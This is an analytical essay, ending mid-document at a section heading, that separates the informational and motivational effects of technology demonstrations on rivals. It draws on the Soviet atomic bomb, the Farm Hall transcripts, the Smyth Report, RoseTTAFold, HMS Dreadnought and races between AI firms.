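# Informational and motivational effects of technology demonstrations on rivals

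## What are the informational and motivational effects of a demonstration?

When a state or firm shows that a new technology works, its rivals may learn that it can be built, roughly how to build it, or how much it costs. The demonstration may also motivate them to fund a project they could have started earlier and to treat it as urgent.

The informational and motivational effects seem to have been separate in the case of the Soviet atomic bomb. By the summer of 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, had supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its components and important dimensions. He also reported that the Americans planned a test in July and would use the weapon against Japan if the test succeeded. Stalin and his circle felt no urgency, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article on the historian David Holloway's book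 of the same name. Stalin did not order a crash programme (a top-priority project that takes resources from other uses to save time) until after Hiroshima.

A *demonstration* is an event from which a rival learns that a capability exists, such as a weapons test, a match against a human champion, a product launch or a published result. The demonstrator need not intend the rival to learn of it. The Soviet Union kept quiet about its first atomic test in August 1949, but the US Naval Research Laboratory detected it, as *Physics Today* (1996) recounts. A demonstration can also come long after the achievement itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of competing AI firms, rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag, and a longer lag lets the firm build a larger lead before anyone responds.

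The *informational effect* of a demonstration is the change in a rival's technical knowledge about whether the technology can be built, by what route and at what cost. The most limited form of this is *feasibility knowledge*, which is knowing that the technology can be built without knowing how. The *motivational effect* is the change in a rival's will, funding and urgency that would occur even if its technical knowledge stayed the same.

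Bostrom (2011) makes similar distinctions in *Information Hazards*, which catalogues the ways true information can lead to harm. A "data hazard" comes from specifics such as a weapon blueprint. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea without the details, and Bostrom adds that the mere proof that a nuclear bomb is possible can help somebody replicate it. Both belong with the informational effect. An "attention hazard" arises when somebody points to a potent possibility already described in the open literature, and an "evocation hazard" arises when a vivid presentation stirs states of mind that a dry account would not. These are closer to the motivational effect because they change *salience*, meaning how visible and understandable an event is to the people who control resources. The categories match only loosely, though, because Bostrom worries partly that drawing attention to a possible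 weapon spares an adversary a long search among the alternatives, which is a technical gain of a sort.

### The private-news test

One can separate the informational and motivational effects in a given case by asking whether the rival would have acted the same way if it had received the same technical facts privately.

One way to separate a demonstration's informational and motivational effects is to ask what the rival would have done if its engineers and leaders had received a secret file instead. The file contains everything technical they would have learned from the demonstration, and they believe it just as firmly, but there are no headlines, frightened legislature or excited investors. If the rival would have done exactly what it did in reality, the demonstration worked through information. If it would have shelved the file, the event must have supplied something else. Many cases presumably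 fall in between, with the file leading to a modest project and the event to a large one. The difference between those two projects is the motivational effect, though formal models allow a finer decomposition.

The Soviet case does not clearly meet the test's condition about belief. Fuchs's reports were the kind of private file the test describes, but Stalin consciously kept his distance from what his intelligence services reported about the American bomb, according to a summary of Holloway's chapter *Stalin and Intelligence*. A leader who doubts a report that a weapon is feasible knows less about its feasibility than one who has seen it destroy a city. If a demonstration removes that doubt, the added certainty is an informational effect.

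So the order of events (spies first, crash programme later) does not settle why Stalin acted. Even two short descriptions of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) explain his decision differently. According to the catalogue description, Stalin launched the programme only after Hiroshima "showed that the bomb could be built", which is an informational explanation. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Hiroshima alerted him to the bomb's strategic importance, which is a motivational one. Choosing between them requires looking more closely at what Stalin believed in July 1945.

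### Why "informational" has to mean technical

An obvious objection to separating informational from motivational effects is that motivation also depends on information. A government that discovers an adversary's new weapon learns about a threat. A firm that watches a competitor's product gain millions of users learns about a market, and a laboratory that thought it was first and finds itself second learns its rank. An economist could describe each of their responses as a sensible update on news, without appealing to emotion. If all news counts as information, there is no separate motivational effect.

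Here, "informational" refers only to technical information. News about threats, markets and rank counts as motivational, even if the rival reasons about it calmly. A perfectly rational rival can therefore respond for motivational reasons alone.

A rough test for classifying a fact is whether it would change the engineers' work if the budget stayed fixed. The fact is technical if they would build something different or revise their estimate of what it costs to build. It is motivational if they would carry on as before and only the size of the budget or the deadline would change. The test depends on the cause of the response, not its form, so a ministry that funds a machine because it has just learned that the machine is cheap to build is responding to a technical fact, even though it is spending more money.

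Some findings still involve both informational and motivational effects. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, examines the spread of models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. Cottier concludes that Google's AI laboratories and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model. In his view, they were held back because they lacked the insight of how useful these models are and how predictably they benefit from scale. The predictability is technical information that an engineer can use to plan a training run, but the usefulness is largely information about value, which counts as motivational under the narrow definition. Treating Cottier's "insight" as a single item will therefore probably attribute too much of the response to information.

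### Proliferation and racing

The two effects describe what a demonstration does to one rival. Among rivals as a group, it can lead to two outcomes that people tend to confuse. *Proliferation* is the spread of a capability to actors that did not have it. *Racing* is when rivals increase their effort or cut safeguards because they fear being behind. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, safety becomes a competitive handicap where speed brings a decisive advantage, and once one company spends less on safety, the others come under pressure to do the same.

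An invented example shows that racing and the spread of a capability can each occur without the other. Two firms, Alder and Birch, make batteries for ferries, and Alder finds a cell that stores twice as much energy. Suppose Alder publishes the full recipe. Birch's engineers read it, finish the model they are working on, and adopt the new cell two years later after completing every fire test, so the capability spreads without a race. Now suppose Alder instead sails a ferry across a strait in front of television cameras and keeps the recipe secret. Birch races to catch up, tripling its research budget and dropping half the fire tests, but after four years it still has no working cell.

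Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a theoretical parallel to the published recipe by modeling laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In this model, the reason to race disappears if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. None can get ahead, each bears all the hazard that its own research adds, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan treats this as an idealized form of open source, and real publication is seldom so complete or prompt.

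Racing without proliferation has a historical parallel that did not even require a demonstration. In the Franck Report (1945), addressed to the Secretary of War, scientists from the American project wrote that the main reason American scientists had urged their government to develop the atomic bomb was their certainty that German scientists were working on one. Germany had demonstrated nothing, and by the time of the report its work appeared to be far less advanced than the American work. A belief about one's position may be enough to change behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this with the finding in its title.

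Information and motivation can each lead to either proliferation or racing. In the ferry example, information led to proliferation and motivation led to racing, but small changes to the example could alter that. With three times the budget, Birch might have found the cell in its third year, and motivation would then have spread the capability. If the published recipe had turned out to be very cheap, a dozen new firms might have rushed to market and skipped the fire tests, and information would then have led to racing. Only cases can show how strong each link is.

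### What secrecy can hold back

The distinction matters most for decisions about secrecy. Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States published a technical history of its bomb project, soon known as the Smyth Report. *The Smyth Report* (2017), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, explains that the security rules allowed only material that was already known, fairly obvious, or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Rules like these, which protect methods, can weaken the informational effect because rivals have to work out the methods themselves. They don't weaken the motivational effect once the result is public, because a leader who has seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima can want one without knowing how to make it.

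To prevent the motivational effect, a government would have to conceal the result as well. The Franck Report made this point in June 1945, before the first nuclear test. It argued that secrecy about the science would protect the United States for a few years at most, since physicists abroad already understood the fundamentals. Without an international agreement, it expected a nuclear arms race to be on in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It therefore treated postponing the demonstration as a separate option from keeping the science secret. If the United States waited, other nations would enter the race reluctantly, working from guesswork, and it could extend its head start.

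They also set out the case against postponement. Other governments might already know a good deal, in which case delay would gain nothing and add to mistrust. Without a demonstration, the project might also struggle to win support at home for further work, so a demonstration could motivate the demonstrator's own funders as well as its rivals.

Concealing a project can also alert rivals to it. By April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov had noticed that American journals were no longer publishing new papers on nuclear physics, and he rightly concluded that there was a secret project, according to Holloway's book as cited in The New York Review of Books. Bostrom notes more generally that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Hidden progress is also a problem among rivals who have agreed to go slowly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*,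 the longer a firm's advances stay hidden, the more attractive it becomes to break the agreement.

### Evidence that can tell the effects apart

Researchers cannot observe how a rival would have acted if it had learned the same information privately rather than from a public demonstration. As a substitute, they can examine what the rival knew beforehand, what it did in the following months, and whether plans already existed.

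Prior knowledge limits the informational effect, because nobody can learn from a demonstration what they already knew. If a rival's own papers, prototypes or intelligence files held the facts, a large response is evidence of a motivational effect. But knowledge is spread unevenly within an organisation. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, used the stolen material to steer research but could not tell his scientists that it existed, according to Carnegie Quarterly. Assessing prior knowledge therefore depends on who knew the facts, whether they believed them, and whether they had any say over funding.

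In the months after a demonstration, a rival that abandons its own design for the one it has just seen has probably learned something, while more money, a new chain of command and a tighter deadline for the existing design suggest motivation. Timing helps a little in distinguishing the two effects, since a leader can sign a decree within days while engineers usually need longer to absorb a method. Budgets and reassigned staff are better evidence than speeches, which are easy to make and may describe work that was already under way.

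Plans that predate the demonstration are the hardest evidence to interpret. If officials drafted a proposal before the demonstration and approved it just after, this suggests that the technical case was ready but the will to act was missing. The same sequence could also occur if the proposal was going to be approved anyway and the demonstration only gave its supporters a good occasion. Drafts, hiring records and earlier budget requests can sometimes help show which explanation is right. Stalin had already approved a small nuclear project early in the war, according to Publishers Weekly, so the crash programme expanded an existing effort.

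A rival's existing plans also affect the *counterfactual speed-up*, which is how much earlier the rival reached a capability than it would have without the demonstration. If the rival would have approved its project three months later anyway, the demonstration brought the start forward by only three months, however much alarm it caused, and any further gain has to come from faster work afterwards. Estimates of the speed-up should have wide margins of error, because nobody can observe when the rival would have reached the capability without the demonstration. Even forecasts of real events can be poor. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes the result of American efforts after 1945 to predict the date of the Soviet bomb as "not an encouraging precedent", although the forecasters had only one adversary to watch and already knew the details of the technology.

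## What can a rival learn technically from seeing that something works?

How much time a demonstration saves a rival depends on which questions the rival's engineers have yet to answer. Physicists in many countries knew most of the principles of the atomic bomb before the American project got under way in 1940. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote the Smyth Report, listed these principles in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962). Physicists knew that neutrons split uranium, that the splitting releases more neutrons, and that a chain reaction might therefore explode. They also knew that the rare isotope uranium-235 splits more readily than the common uranium-238, and they understood the principles behind every method the project later used to separate the two. They did not know whether a bomb of practical military value could be built. Smyth wrote that the bombing of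 Hiroshima showed the whole world that it could.

At a minimum, a rival learns that the technology is possible. It also wants to know which method works, and the news from Hiroshima did not show that. There were several possible ways to separate uranium-235, and a rival could avoid separating it by using a reactor to produce plutonium, a different explosive.

A rival can also learn the project's scale and cost, which tend to become public with the result because somebody has to account for the money. Reports of a $2 billion project soon followed the bombing, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014). Because the pioneer's spending includes failed approaches, a follower with similar industry can hope to spend less, while a follower without that industry learns mainly that it has to build one.

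A demonstration can also give rivals clues about how the technology works. American chemists who analysed fallout from the Soviet test of 1949 could tell that the bomb had used plutonium. A product on sale reveals more than a weapons test because a competitor can buy it and take it apart or, if it is a language model, train its own system on the model's answers.

### A search among four routes

Knowing that something works can help a rival much less than knowing how to build it. Suppose there are four possible ways to build it, each takes a year to try, and the rival can try only one at a time. There is a 50% chance that none of them works, and if one does, it is equally likely to be any of the four.

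Now suppose a competitor proves that the technology works but reveals nothing else. The 50% risk is gone, but the rival still has to search for an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 years. If the competitor also reveals the route, the rival needs one year.

Revealing the route therefore saves 1.5 years on average. The time saved by learning only that the technology works depends on what the rival already planned to do. A rival committed to trying all four routes saves no time, because if the technology is possible, the rival would have found the working route in an average of 2.5 years anyway.

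The proof matters to a rival that was holding back. A full search takes four years if nothing works and an average of 2.5 if something does. Without the proof, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the search takes 3.25 years on average and succeeds half the time. Starting makes sense only if success is worth more than 6.5 years of the project's budget. With the proof, that threshold falls to 2.5 years. A rival that values the technology at four years of budget, for example, will now begin a search it would otherwise have declined.

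The proof can also keep a rival from giving up. After three failed attempts, a rival without it should believe there is only a 20% chance that any route works, and a nervous funder may well cancel the project. A rival with the proof knows after the same failures that the fourth route must work. Knowing only that the technology is feasible therefore affects a rival largely by ending its hesitation.

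In a real search, a rich rival can try all four routes at once, and then learning which one works saves money but no time. The right route may also account for most of the work, as it did for the atomic bomb, which required building enormous factories.

### Farm Hall

The closest thing to a record of rival scientists reacting to a demonstration comes from Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. British intelligence held ten German scientists there from July 1945 and secretly recorded them. The group included Otto Hahn, co-discoverer of fission, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist of the German uranium project. The scientists believed they were well ahead of the Allies.

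On 6 August, shortly before dinner, the officer in charge told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others at the table. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word "uranium". When the others said no, he decided that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that some American dilettante was bluffing. The disbelief lasted until the official bulletin at nine o'clock. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) prints the exchange with a technical commentary.

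The scientists then tried to work out from the project's reported size how the Americans had separated the uranium. In GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the chemist Paul Harteck guesses that they used mass spectrographs (machines that sort atoms by weight) or a photochemical process, while his colleague Karl Wirtz suggests photochemistry or diffusion. Harteck estimates that one cheap spectrograph might produce a milligram of uranium-235 a day, so a hundred thousand would be enough. Heisenberg thinks this fits the reported workforce of 180,000. The Americans had in fact used both mass spectrographs and diffusion.

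Hahn also wrongly inferred that the Americans had made their explosive before they had a working reactor. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) points out that the Americans had achieved a chain reaction in December 1942 and had since produced plutonium in large reactors. A rival that sees only the result can easily mistake the order of the steps that led to it.

Heisenberg's account of the bomb that night was partly right. He told Hahn that it needed nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, and that a reactor running on slow neutrons could not explode in the same way. But his estimate of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, was badly wrong. He reasoned that splitting enough atoms would take about 80 generations of neutrons, each travelling roughly 6 centimetres before its next collision. A neutron that takes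 80 steps of that length in random directions ends up about 54 centimetres (√80 × 6) from where it began, and he took that distance as the radius of the bomb.

He put the weight at about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy calculate that a sphere of that size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. His method was wrong as well as his arithmetic. A bomb only has to be large enough for new neutrons to appear faster than they escape through the surface, so it does not have to contain the whole path of 80 generations.

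On 14 August, Heisenberg gave the other internees a lecture with a sound theory and a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres, according to *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015). A uranium sphere of that radius weighs roughly 19 kilograms. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) judges that he had independently reproduced the calculation in the Los Alamos Primer, the laboratory's 1943 introduction to bomb physics, as far as his knowledge of one key constant allowed. The news itself may have helped him a little, since an aircraft had carried the bomb, which ruled out the 13-ton version.

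How much Heisenberg had known before is still in dispute. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argues that Heisenberg made the random-walk error as early as 1940 and kept to it. On this view, which Amand Lucas sets out in Europhysics News (2007), a false estimate of several tons led Germany to give its bomb project low priority. Meyer and Schwarz reply that Rose misread a ratio in Heisenberg's wartime report to the army. They write that the report contained no theory of a bomb but already stated that an explosion required almost pure uranium-235, and that Heisenberg could have deduced the critical radius from its reactor equations. They think he used the random walk on 6 August only to simplify matters for Hahn, who was a chemist.

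Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to suppose that Heisenberg understood more than he told Hahn. But Hahn remembered an earlier figure of 50 kilograms and asked why it had become two tons. Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg after the war and writes sympathetically about him, collects other small estimates from 1942, including a reported remark that a bomb able to destroy a city would be about the size of a pineapple. He thinks Heisenberg made only rough guesses and then forgot them, which seems plausible.

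Most participants in the dispute accept that Heisenberg had not worked out a proper theory of the bomb before August 1945. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, drew the same conclusion from the tapes in *The German Uranium Project* (2000). He added that Heisenberg "could have derived the information if he had tried", as quoted in *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*. Heisenberg told Hahn he hadn't tried because he had never believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. If he was being candid, this is the hesitation in the four-route example. He had been able to work out the theory for years but didn't believe it would lead anywhere, and once he did, it took him about a week. Wounded pride and having little else to do may also have motivated him, and we cannot separate their effects from that of the technical news using the transcripts.

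A mistaken belief that something is feasible can have much the same effect as proof. Early in the war, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Britain that a bomb needed only about a pound of uranium-235. This was far too little, because they had assumed over-optimistic nuclear constants. Lucas credits their figure with giving the British project the highest priority and later helping to start the American one, although nobody had demonstrated anything.

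Understanding the theory was still a long way from building a weapon. Heisenberg remarked that night that Soviet physicists could build a bomb too, since there was "not much to it" once one understood fission, apart from separating the isotopes. Isotope separation made up most of the work of the Manhattan Project.

### RoseTTAFold

In software, the gap between understanding and building can be much smaller. In late 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins before the measured shapes are published. AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin, with a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

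DeepMind presented only the outline of its method at the contest. The network worked directly from aligned sequences of related proteins instead of from statistics derived from them. It used attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate distant parts of its input. It also produced atomic coordinates directly, so DeepMind could train the whole system at once on the final structure. DeepMind kept the code and many details that a rival would want for copying the method private until July 2021.

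David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington explored designs based on these ideas and arrived at RoseTTAFold, which Minkyung Baek, Baker and colleagues describe in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (2021). RoseTTAFold passes information back and forth between three tracks: the protein's sequence, the distances between its parts, and its coordinates in space. They posted a preprint in June 2021, about six and a half months after the contest and a month before DeepMind published its full method.

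RoseTTAFold predicted the structures of the CASP14 proteins better than any contest entry except AlphaFold 2, which was still clearly more accurate. Baek and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including hardware that limited the size of the models they could try and DeepMind's heavier use of computing for each prediction.

Baker's team learned that high accuracy was possible and, within days, roughly what kind of network had achieved it, so nobody can say how far they would have got from knowing only that it was possible. They were also unusually well prepared to use the information, because they had finished second in the same contest and had spent years developing their own software. A laboratory new to the subject would presumably have gained far less from the same talk.

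### What does not travel with the news

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi build a general argument on this kind of difference in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Bomb designers told them in interviews that equations and computer programs left a great deal to judgement, which newcomers acquired over years of working beside experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that later nuclear powers were not quick to build a bomb, even with information from earlier ones. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but its first test still came more than five years after its 1947 decision to build a bomb. They conclude that each new programme partly had to reinvent the weapon. They add that the world might to some extent "uninvent"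 it if every designer retired without training a successor.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli extend the argument to industry in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They hold that weapons have become harder to imitate as they have become more complex, because an imitator must already have many specialised suppliers, test facilities and experienced teams. Before the First World War, Germany responded to the British battleship *Dreadnought* with comparable ships within a few years. China found it much harder to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive espionage. Jet engines were particularly difficult, because photographs and stolen drawings do not supply the skill to make a turbine blade.

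In August 1944, Wellerstein notes, the Los Alamos divisions defined by physics held only about a fifth of the laboratory's personnel, slightly more than administration did. The rest of the technical staff were doing work that a rival could not learn from any announcement.

Software does not require a rival to make a physical part such as a turbine blade. Anyone with a program's code and a model's *weights*, the numbers it acquires in training, can run the model without learning how to train it. DeepMind released both for AlphaFold 2 in July 2021, and biologists who could never have built the system were soon using it. Rivals can use a capability this way, but only after publication or theft, since a demonstration alone provides neither code nor weights.

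It is weaker for the ability to build the next system. DeepMind did not release AlphaFold 2's training code, so outside researchers who wanted to retrain or change the model had to write their own, in a project called OpenFold. They succeeded, which suggests that tacit knowledge is a lower barrier in software than in metallurgy. But they were specialists with a great deal of computing power and a detailed published paper to follow.

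### Was feasibility the bomb's only real secret?

Many people have thought the bomb's only real secret was that it worked, which is odd if skill and factories matter this much. The idea spread soon after the war, when many atomic scientists were telling Congress that there was no great secret to protect. A stronger version, in print by 1950, held that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. Smyth stated the idea officially in 1962, writing that "This was the great disclosure, an atomic bomb could be made" and that any large industrial country with competent scientists could then make one in time.

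Censors removed a lot from the Smyth Report, which suggests that feasibility was not the only valuable secret. The report's chapter on the bomb states that security prevents discussion of "many of the most important phases of this work", in the text Atomic Archive reproduces as *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. According to Wellerstein, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, disliked the draft chapters about his laboratory because so much of its real work was missing.

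Smyth named two of the omissions. One was the nature of the barriers the Oak Ridge plant used to filter uranium gas. The other was that xenon, a by-product of fission, strongly absorbs neutrons, which had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford from running. He called such information "of enormous value" to people trying to build atomic weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the slogan.

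Implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives, was another secret. In 1946, a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb wrote a book filling in the physics behind the Smyth Report. Security concerns delayed its publication until 1948, and officials persuaded the group to drop its discussion of implosion. The son of one member tells the story in a letter printed below *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025).

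Graham argues that the Smyth Report deliberately misled foreign governments by presenting the bomb as the work of physicists and leaving out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. The physicist Frank von Hippel objects in another letter that the report was accurate. He writes that rivals found it useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. Von Hippel's argument is stronger, because leaving things out openly is different from falsifying them, and a competent rival could see where the gaps were.

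Rivals could learn more from the report than that a bomb was feasible. Six days after the scientists at Farm Hall had been guessing at separation methods, anyone could read which methods the Americans had pursued and that reactors had made plutonium. In the four-route example, this is close to revealing which route works, and it would have spared a rival some of the search.

Smyth doubted that anyone could estimate how much published information or spying had helped other countries, but he thought neither had mattered much compared with the basic principles and the certainty of success. By 1962, he did not think even a delay of a year or two was very important. But he was defending his own report, and a year or two might have mattered a great deal to a government planning in 1946. The Soviet Union also had the design of the Nagasaki bomb from its spies, as von Hippel notes, so its success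 does not show what a country could do knowing only that a bomb was possible.

Smyth's best evidence was the hydrogen bomb. The United States released no official information about it, yet the Soviet Union built one "with great rapidity". But by then the Soviet Union had its own reactors, designers and test sites. A rival that already has these can do a great deal with only the knowledge that something works.

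## How does a demonstration create will, money and urgency?

A rival that has the skills to copy a new technology still needs somebody to pay for the work. Leaders usually have to notice the demonstration and see it as a threat or a prize worth having, and people who already had a plan have to present it as the answer. Then a ministry, parliament or company board moves money and staff to the project.

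This chain can break at any point. The news may reach leaders only in a technical report they never read, or they may understand the event and decide that it doesn't matter. If nobody has a plan ready, the alarm may fade before anyone can write one. Even a popular plan can fail because the treasury is short of money or the organisation can't change how it works.

### Policy windows and focusing events

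Political scientists have studied this chain mainly in domestic policy, after events such as plane crashes and oil spills. The best-known account comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy for a 1984 book. As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains, Kingdon described three independent "streams": the problems that policymakers recognise, proposed solutions, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A *policy window* is a short period in which advocates can bring all three together.

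*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) explains that policymakers' attention jumps quickly between issues, but a major proposal can take years or decades to develop and win acceptance. By the time a window of opportunity opens, in Kingdon's words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Successful advocates therefore prepare a solution and wait for a problem to attach it to. Attention often rises and falls without any major policy change.

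A *focusing event* can open a policy window. Kingdon used the term loosely, but Thomas Birkland limits it to sudden, rare events that cause harm or suggest future harm, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) argues that such events can break a deadlock or accelerate an existing trend but do not create new policies by themselves. Congress passed the Patriot Act quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not begin until more than a year after them.

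Kingdon and Birkland would therefore both expect a rival's demonstration to speed up existing proposals more than it creates new ones. The demonstration may also get credit for a change that was already under way. Birkland cites research that found the American nuclear power industry's prospects had collapsed by 1974, though many people believe the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 ended its growth.

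Birkland describes how opponents of a proposal try to slow the debate until the first alarm has passed and people start to consider the costs. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, also found that the effects of an event vary with the groups already active in that area of policy. The same demonstration might therefore lead to a much larger programme in a country with an organised lobby for the technology than in a country without one.

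The theory has limits. Cairney notes that in a severe crisis, old ideas and the people who held them can lose their influence together, which leaves room for something new. Birkland concedes that we can judge how much an event focused attention only from its later effects, so his theory is more useful for explaining a response than for predicting one. Unlike an oil spill, a demonstration can also supply a solution along with the problem, since a government alarmed by a rival's new ship can order a similar one.

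### The demonstration point

A policy window can help a government decide to act, but it doesn't provide the means to succeed. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) studies how new ways of fighting spread between countries after what Horowitz calls the *demonstration point*, the first time an action by the pioneer makes "the potential of its full capabilities" reasonably well known (quoted in *Book Review*, Yale Review of International Studies). For nuclear weapons, it was Hiroshima. An early trial that reveals only part of what a weapon can do would be a demonstration in the broader sense, but not a demonstration point as Horowitz defines it.

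After that point, whether a state can adopt the innovation depends on its finances and its capacity to reorganise. The financial burden comes mostly from the cost of each unit and is lower if the technology also has civilian uses. Reorganising means changing how a military recruits, trains and operates. Horowitz expects this to be easier for a military that defines its task broadly, spends more on experiments, and has been through a recent defeat or change of regime. Innovations that require more money and reorganisation should spread more slowly.

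States can also respond to an innovation without copying it, by looking for a way to counter it or by changing their alliances. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and reorganisation, and most countries have preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

The Yale reviewer objects that Horowitz explains the supply of new weapons but not the demand for them. North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies, while South Korea abandoned its programme after the United States extended its nuclear protection. The reviewer also finds organisational capacity so loosely defined that a researcher could infer it from a state's success and then use it to explain that success. Horowitz claims only that capacity is necessary, which is consistent with the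 North Korean example. But the example shows that a government with enough will can find more money to spend, so motivation and finance are not fully separate.

### HMS *Dreadnought*

Britain launched the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* on 10 February 1906. Earlier battleships carried guns of several sizes, which made their fire hard to control, and their steam engines could not run at full speed for long. *Dreadnought* had heavy guns of a single size and used turbines.

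Britain finished the first all-big-gun battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, but the idea was already public. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had published it in 1903, and the British Admiralty knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies had similar plans, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Dreadnought, HMS*. Japan had begun building one, the *Satsuma*, five months before Britain began *Dreadnought*. Because of a gun shortage, the *Satsuma* received only four of its planned twelve 12-inch guns, as Theatrum Belli's *10 février 1906 : Lancement du cuirassé révolutionnaire « HMS Dreadnought »* recounts.

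Germany's response to Britain's *Dreadnought* drew heavily on older plans. In 1900 the Reichstag, the German parliament, had refused to fund six large cruisers. In November 1905 Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the Imperial Naval Office, drafted a plan to ask for them again (Seligmann and Epkenhans 2024, *Obstacles, Success, and Risks*). Britain was already building *Dreadnought*, so news of it might have influenced the plan, but the request was five years old. In 1906 the Reichstag approved the six cruisers, along with extra money for dreadnought-type ships and for enlarging the canal those ships would have to pass through.

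In 1908, Germany adopted a second old proposal, to shorten the 25-year service life of large ships so that the navy would replace them sooner. According to *England and the German Fleet* (Tirpitz, 1920), the Kaiser and the Navy League, a pressure group, had wanted Tirpitz to do this in 1905–06, but he refused and offered to resign. Two years later he introduced the change himself, after the political parties had begun competing to support it. The law did not increase the planned number of ships, but construction rose from three large ships a year to four (Bönker, 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*).

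*Dreadnought*'s clearest effect was to make each new ship larger and more expensive. Tirpitz wrote that Britain had forced this expense on Germany, but he was defending his record after Germany lost the war. The ship also affected German designs, which had carried no more than four heavy guns until news of it arrived. Britain's decision to build such a ship may have had an informational effect by giving German designers confidence. But the basic idea had been in print for years, so the need to match an opponent seems a better explanation.

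Horowitz argues that the new type of ship helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany did not have a large, outdated fleet to replace or convert. But Germany had trouble paying for the new ships. Seligmann and Epkenhans estimate that the imperial debt rose from about 3.2 billion marks in 1905 to 4.8 billion in 1910, and the political parties could not agree on thorough tax reform. Britain raised taxes and built faster. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought-type battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, compared with Germany's 26.

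### Four motives

Rivals can respond to the same event out of fear of attack, a desire for prestige, fear of losing a market, or a new sense of permission. Several of these motives may be present at once, and they can lead to different kinds of response.

A rival can respond to a threat much smaller than it believes. Fear of attack was strong in Germany even before the launch of *Dreadnought*. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a British naval official, said that the Royal Navy could strike before the other side had read in the newspapers that war had begun. Tirpitz recalled that pressure for a larger fleet followed. But Bönker writes that until well after 1906, British shipbuilding responded mainly to other concerns, including possible wars with France and Russia.

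Prestige matters when a country wants others to see it as an equal. Bönker writes that political parties in both Britain and Germany came to treat a first-rate navy as the mark of a strong nation, whatever the military balance. Ship launches became popular spectacles. The navy's prestige may help explain why German naval leaders struggled to admit that they had lost the race, although clear-headed observers had seen it almost from the start.

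A firm that fears losing customers has a reason to release a product quickly, even if it is not very good. This motive can be hard to recognise because firms may describe it as something else. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that American AI companies increasingly presented their work as a contest with China. She suggests several reasons, including avoiding regulation and gaining an advantage in the domestic market, though she thinks some company leaders sincerely fear an adversary's lead.

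Permission works differently, because the rival may already have the technology. Suppose Birch, the battery firm in the ferry example, has a cell as good as Alder's but refuses to sell it because a fire could ruin the company's name. Alder's ferry then sails and passengers queue to board. Birch's managers decide the public will accept the risk and approve the sale. Birch's engineers have learned nothing, and its budget is the same. If Alder's ferry had run for years without a fire, Birch would also have gained technical evidence about safety, and the effect would have been partly informational.

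A firm that only needed permission can respond within weeks because it has no research to fund. It can also race by dropping safeguards, without increasing its effort. Google's greater tolerance of risk after OpenAI released ChatGPT may be an example.

### Who is surprised

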